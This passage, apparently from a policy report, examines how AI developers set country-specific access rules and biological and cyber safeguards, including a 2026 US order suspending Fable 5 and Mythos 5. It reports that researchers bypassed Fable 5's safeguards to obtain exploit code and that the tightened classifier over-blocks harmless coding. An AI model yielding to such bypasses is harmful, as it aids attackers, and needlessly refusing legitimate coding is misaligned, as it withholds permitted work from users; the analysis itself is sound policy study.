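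That announcement also restricted access by ownership as well as location. Companies in unsupported regions had been using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, so Anthropic excluded any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of such a region. This includes any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. If a Chinese drug company bought 60 per cent of a biotechnology firm in Lyon, the firm would lose access to Claude even if its staff, laboratory and research stayed the same. Under the written policy, a Chinese citizen at a university in Lyon could still use Claude.

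### Default settings in the countries that get service

METR's comparison of safety policies, updated in December 2025, quotes the capabilities that would lead each developer to strengthen its protections. The next table lists these beside the known safeguards on each company's models. It draws on the tests by SecureBio, LatchBio and others, and on The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all monitor account activity.

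| Developer | Biological threshold in its policy, December 2025 | Safeguards on its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; at a higher level, substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Classifier that sends life-science research questions from Fable to Opus models; monitoring |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices making known threats; at a higher level, help to experts making new ones | Training on dual-use requests; filter; monitoring |
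| Google DeepMind | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Filter; monitoring |
| xAI | Malicious use, including biological weapons, which it judges largely by benchmark scores | Filter |
| Meta | Several levels, from low-skilled groups with known weapons to well-resourced groups with new ones | Policy of stopping development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
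| Mistral | No policy among the twelve METR found | Separate classifier whose threshold the operator sets |
| Moonshot AI | No policy among the twelve METR found | Refusals trained into open weights |

The policies distinguish between attackers by skill and resources. Anthropic's higher threshold comes closest to mentioning countries, but it covers help for any state's weapons programme. A company hosting Mistral's classifier and Moonshot's open models could use different settings in Paris and São Paulo without either developer knowing.

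Anthropic has published the most detail about a general model's biological settings. When it narrowed Fable 5's classifier in August 2026, it explained the new boundary by subject and reported how much rerouting fell across its products, but not by country. For businesses that need their data to stay in one region, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* promises the same models with the same performance. It names Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 but not Fable. A French hospital that had to process its data in Europe might therefore get a less capable model than one that did not.

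Company statements cannot prove that the settings are the same everywhere, since a developer could change a threshold in one country without announcing it. Outsiders could test whether they are by opening ordinary accounts in several supported countries and sending the same dual-use prompts, in the same language, from each. They would need to test every country at the same time, because SecureBio found that refusal rates can change considerably within three months.

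Researchers could afford to run such a test. If a model refuses about half of the prompts, they need roughly 1,600 answers from each of two countries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Asking SecureBio's 149 dual-use prompts ten times each would produce 1,490 answers per country. Repeated answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a careful team would write more prompts.

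Eligibility for trusted access has varied by country, as it did for Mythos 5.1 and GPT‑Rosalind. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that these companies deny service by country and describe a common default for everyone else. It does not show that scientists in every supported country can get the same help.

### Whether the law came first

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger biological safeguards shortly before the EU's duties began. If EU law had led developers to protect their models worldwide, one would expect the safeguards to have come afterwards.

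| Date | Developers | Law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First safety policy with capability thresholds | EU still negotiating the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise such policies at a summit in Seoul | – |
| August 2024 | – | AI Act enters into force |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | – |
| July 2025 | OpenAI does the same for ChatGPT agent | EU publishes its Code of Practice |
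| August 2025 | – | EU duties for systemic-risk models begin |
| June 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked | – |
| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows that block | European Commission can begin to fine providers |

The entry for May 2025 refers to AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a stricter set of deployment and security standards. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that writes about AI for the life sciences, says Anthropic activated them when it launched Claude Opus 4.

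These dates rule out existing penalties as the companies' reason for acting, but they may have been anticipating the AI Act. By May 2025 the Act had been in force for nine months, and a company building classifiers that spring would have known that its European duties were coming.

Anticipation explains the earlier policies less well. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September, before EU negotiators had agreed on a final text. Naver, a South Korean company, had a policy covering biochemical weapons by December 2025, the month before South Korea's AI law took effect. Voluntary commitments like those made in Seoul and pressure from other developers could have led to these policies without an EU law.

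The models' growing abilities best explain the timing. Both companies had promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level. OpenAI had warned that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". When it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it treated the system as having reached that level. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit the same explanation. Citing the model's abilities, the company blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 two months before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, and it loosened the block in the month that power began.

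The law may still help keep safeguards uniform, because a developer that wanted weaker safeguards in Brazil might face legal obstacles in the EU and California that did not exist in May 2025.

Anthropic's text watermark is a clearer case of EU law changing a product. In July 2026 the company and 190 others signed an EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Anthropic says the code required it to mark text from models released after 2 August in a way that software can detect but readers cannot see. It describes the mark as a feature of the models' outputs and mentions no exception for users outside Europe.

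Here the change followed the law, and the company named the law as its reason. The watermark also meets the conditions for a Brussels effect better than a biology classifier does. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of answers, so few customers in Texas have a reason to leave over it. Text also crosses borders easily, so marking only what people write in Europe would miss much of what Europeans read. A strict biology classifier withholds useful answers from paying customers, so a company has more to gain from limiting it to one market.

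### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to HLTH (2026), selected biology researchers could also use Mythos 5.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The letter cited national security but did not explain the concern in detail. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lawyers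 at Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, Americans included, and left its other models running. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region. The company's statement that day said only that it had acted "to ensure compliance". On 15 June, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone because it could not separate users by nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed this on 30 June and added that the order had taken effect immediately.

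Better checks on account holders might not have been enough. Many businesses connect Claude to their own software, and Greenberg Traurig pointed out that their foreign employees could use a controlled model indirectly this way. Suppose an American hospital had built a tool on Fable 5 for 500 staff, 40 of them foreign nationals. Anthropic would have seen only one American customer, so to obey the order, the hospital would have had to sort its employees by nationality or switch the tool off.

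The dispute was about cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration feared hostile actors could bypass the models' protections.

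Anthropic replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. In its own tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the tests were accurate, the order withheld from foreigners something they could probably get without an American company's permission.

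On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which MeriTalk describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Bove puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

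Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the method Amazon reported, and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic announced no separate version for Americans, so they got the stricter classifier too, although the government had first expressed its concern as a ban on foreigners. A single version suited the problem, since an American could have used the same method, and it spared Anthropic from having to establish users' nationality. But it also meant that American programmers had more of their work interrupted.

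Most biologists probably lost little during the suspension, because Fable 5 was already sending almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The virologist in Lyon could have got much the same answer on 13 June as on 11 June by selecting Opus 4.8 herself. The few biology researchers who had been using Mythos 5 lost much more, and the approval of 26 June would have helped them only if their institutions also counted as critical infrastructure.

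Foreign partners waited longest for access. Project Glasswing has members abroad, and Anthropic has announced an extension of the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 30 June the company was still discussing access for international partners with the US government. Two months later, Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organisations at first. The difference in access between countries had therefore outlasted the export controls, through decisions Anthropic was making with the government.

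*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners. A developer can follow a request like that more easily than a ban on foreign nationals, because it needs only a list of approved organisations, not the nationality of every user. If a government's concern is that untrustworthy people might use a model, vetting partners also addresses that more directly than checking nationality does.

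### Identity checks after the suspension

Harvey predicted that AI providers might need identity checks and separate access rules for each country if nationality determined who could use a model. Anthropic published an identity-check policy on 17 June, five days after the order. But The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes an Anthropic spokesman, Thariq Shihipar, who said the policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

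The policy's timing and the documents it accepts support him. It took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 had returned to users around the world. Anthropic also accepts driving licences as proof of identity, and a foreigner who lives in Texas can have a Texas licence, so the checks could not have enforced the June order unless Anthropic changed which documents it accepted. Anthropic could still require a similar check for a particular model later.

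Checking everyone would also bring legal risks. The selfie check creates a template of the user's face, and The Next Web notes that Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent. A developer that collected it from 100,000 people in Illinois without that consent could owe at least $100 million. The developer would be taking that risk to enforce a distinction that the government dropped within three weeks in June 2026.

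### Grok's image rules

Image generation settings did vary by country in at least one case. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. X responded by preventing all users from editing photographs with Grok to put real people in revealing clothes. Where such images were illegal, it also blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing.

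Companies can fairly easily block an image only in the countries where it is illegal, because those countries' laws describe the forbidden content. The European and American laws on frontier AI do not describe any forbidden kinds of biology answer, so a developer has no local rule to check an answer against.

Abusive images, like dangerous biological answers, can cause harm across borders. A woman in London can suffer from a picture that a user abroad made lawfully, so a regional block matches the company's legal duties better than it contains the harm. The block can still prevent much of that harm, because many of the people who make these images act on impulse and won't bother to hide their location. The greatest biological danger, however, comes from a very small number of determined people, who have much more reason to look for a way around a block.

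X added local restrictions to a rule that applied everywhere, so a country that asked for more protection did not expose its neighbours to extra risk. A developer could do the same in biology by adding refusals where a government demanded them, but loosening the worldwide minimum for one country would endanger people elsewhere.
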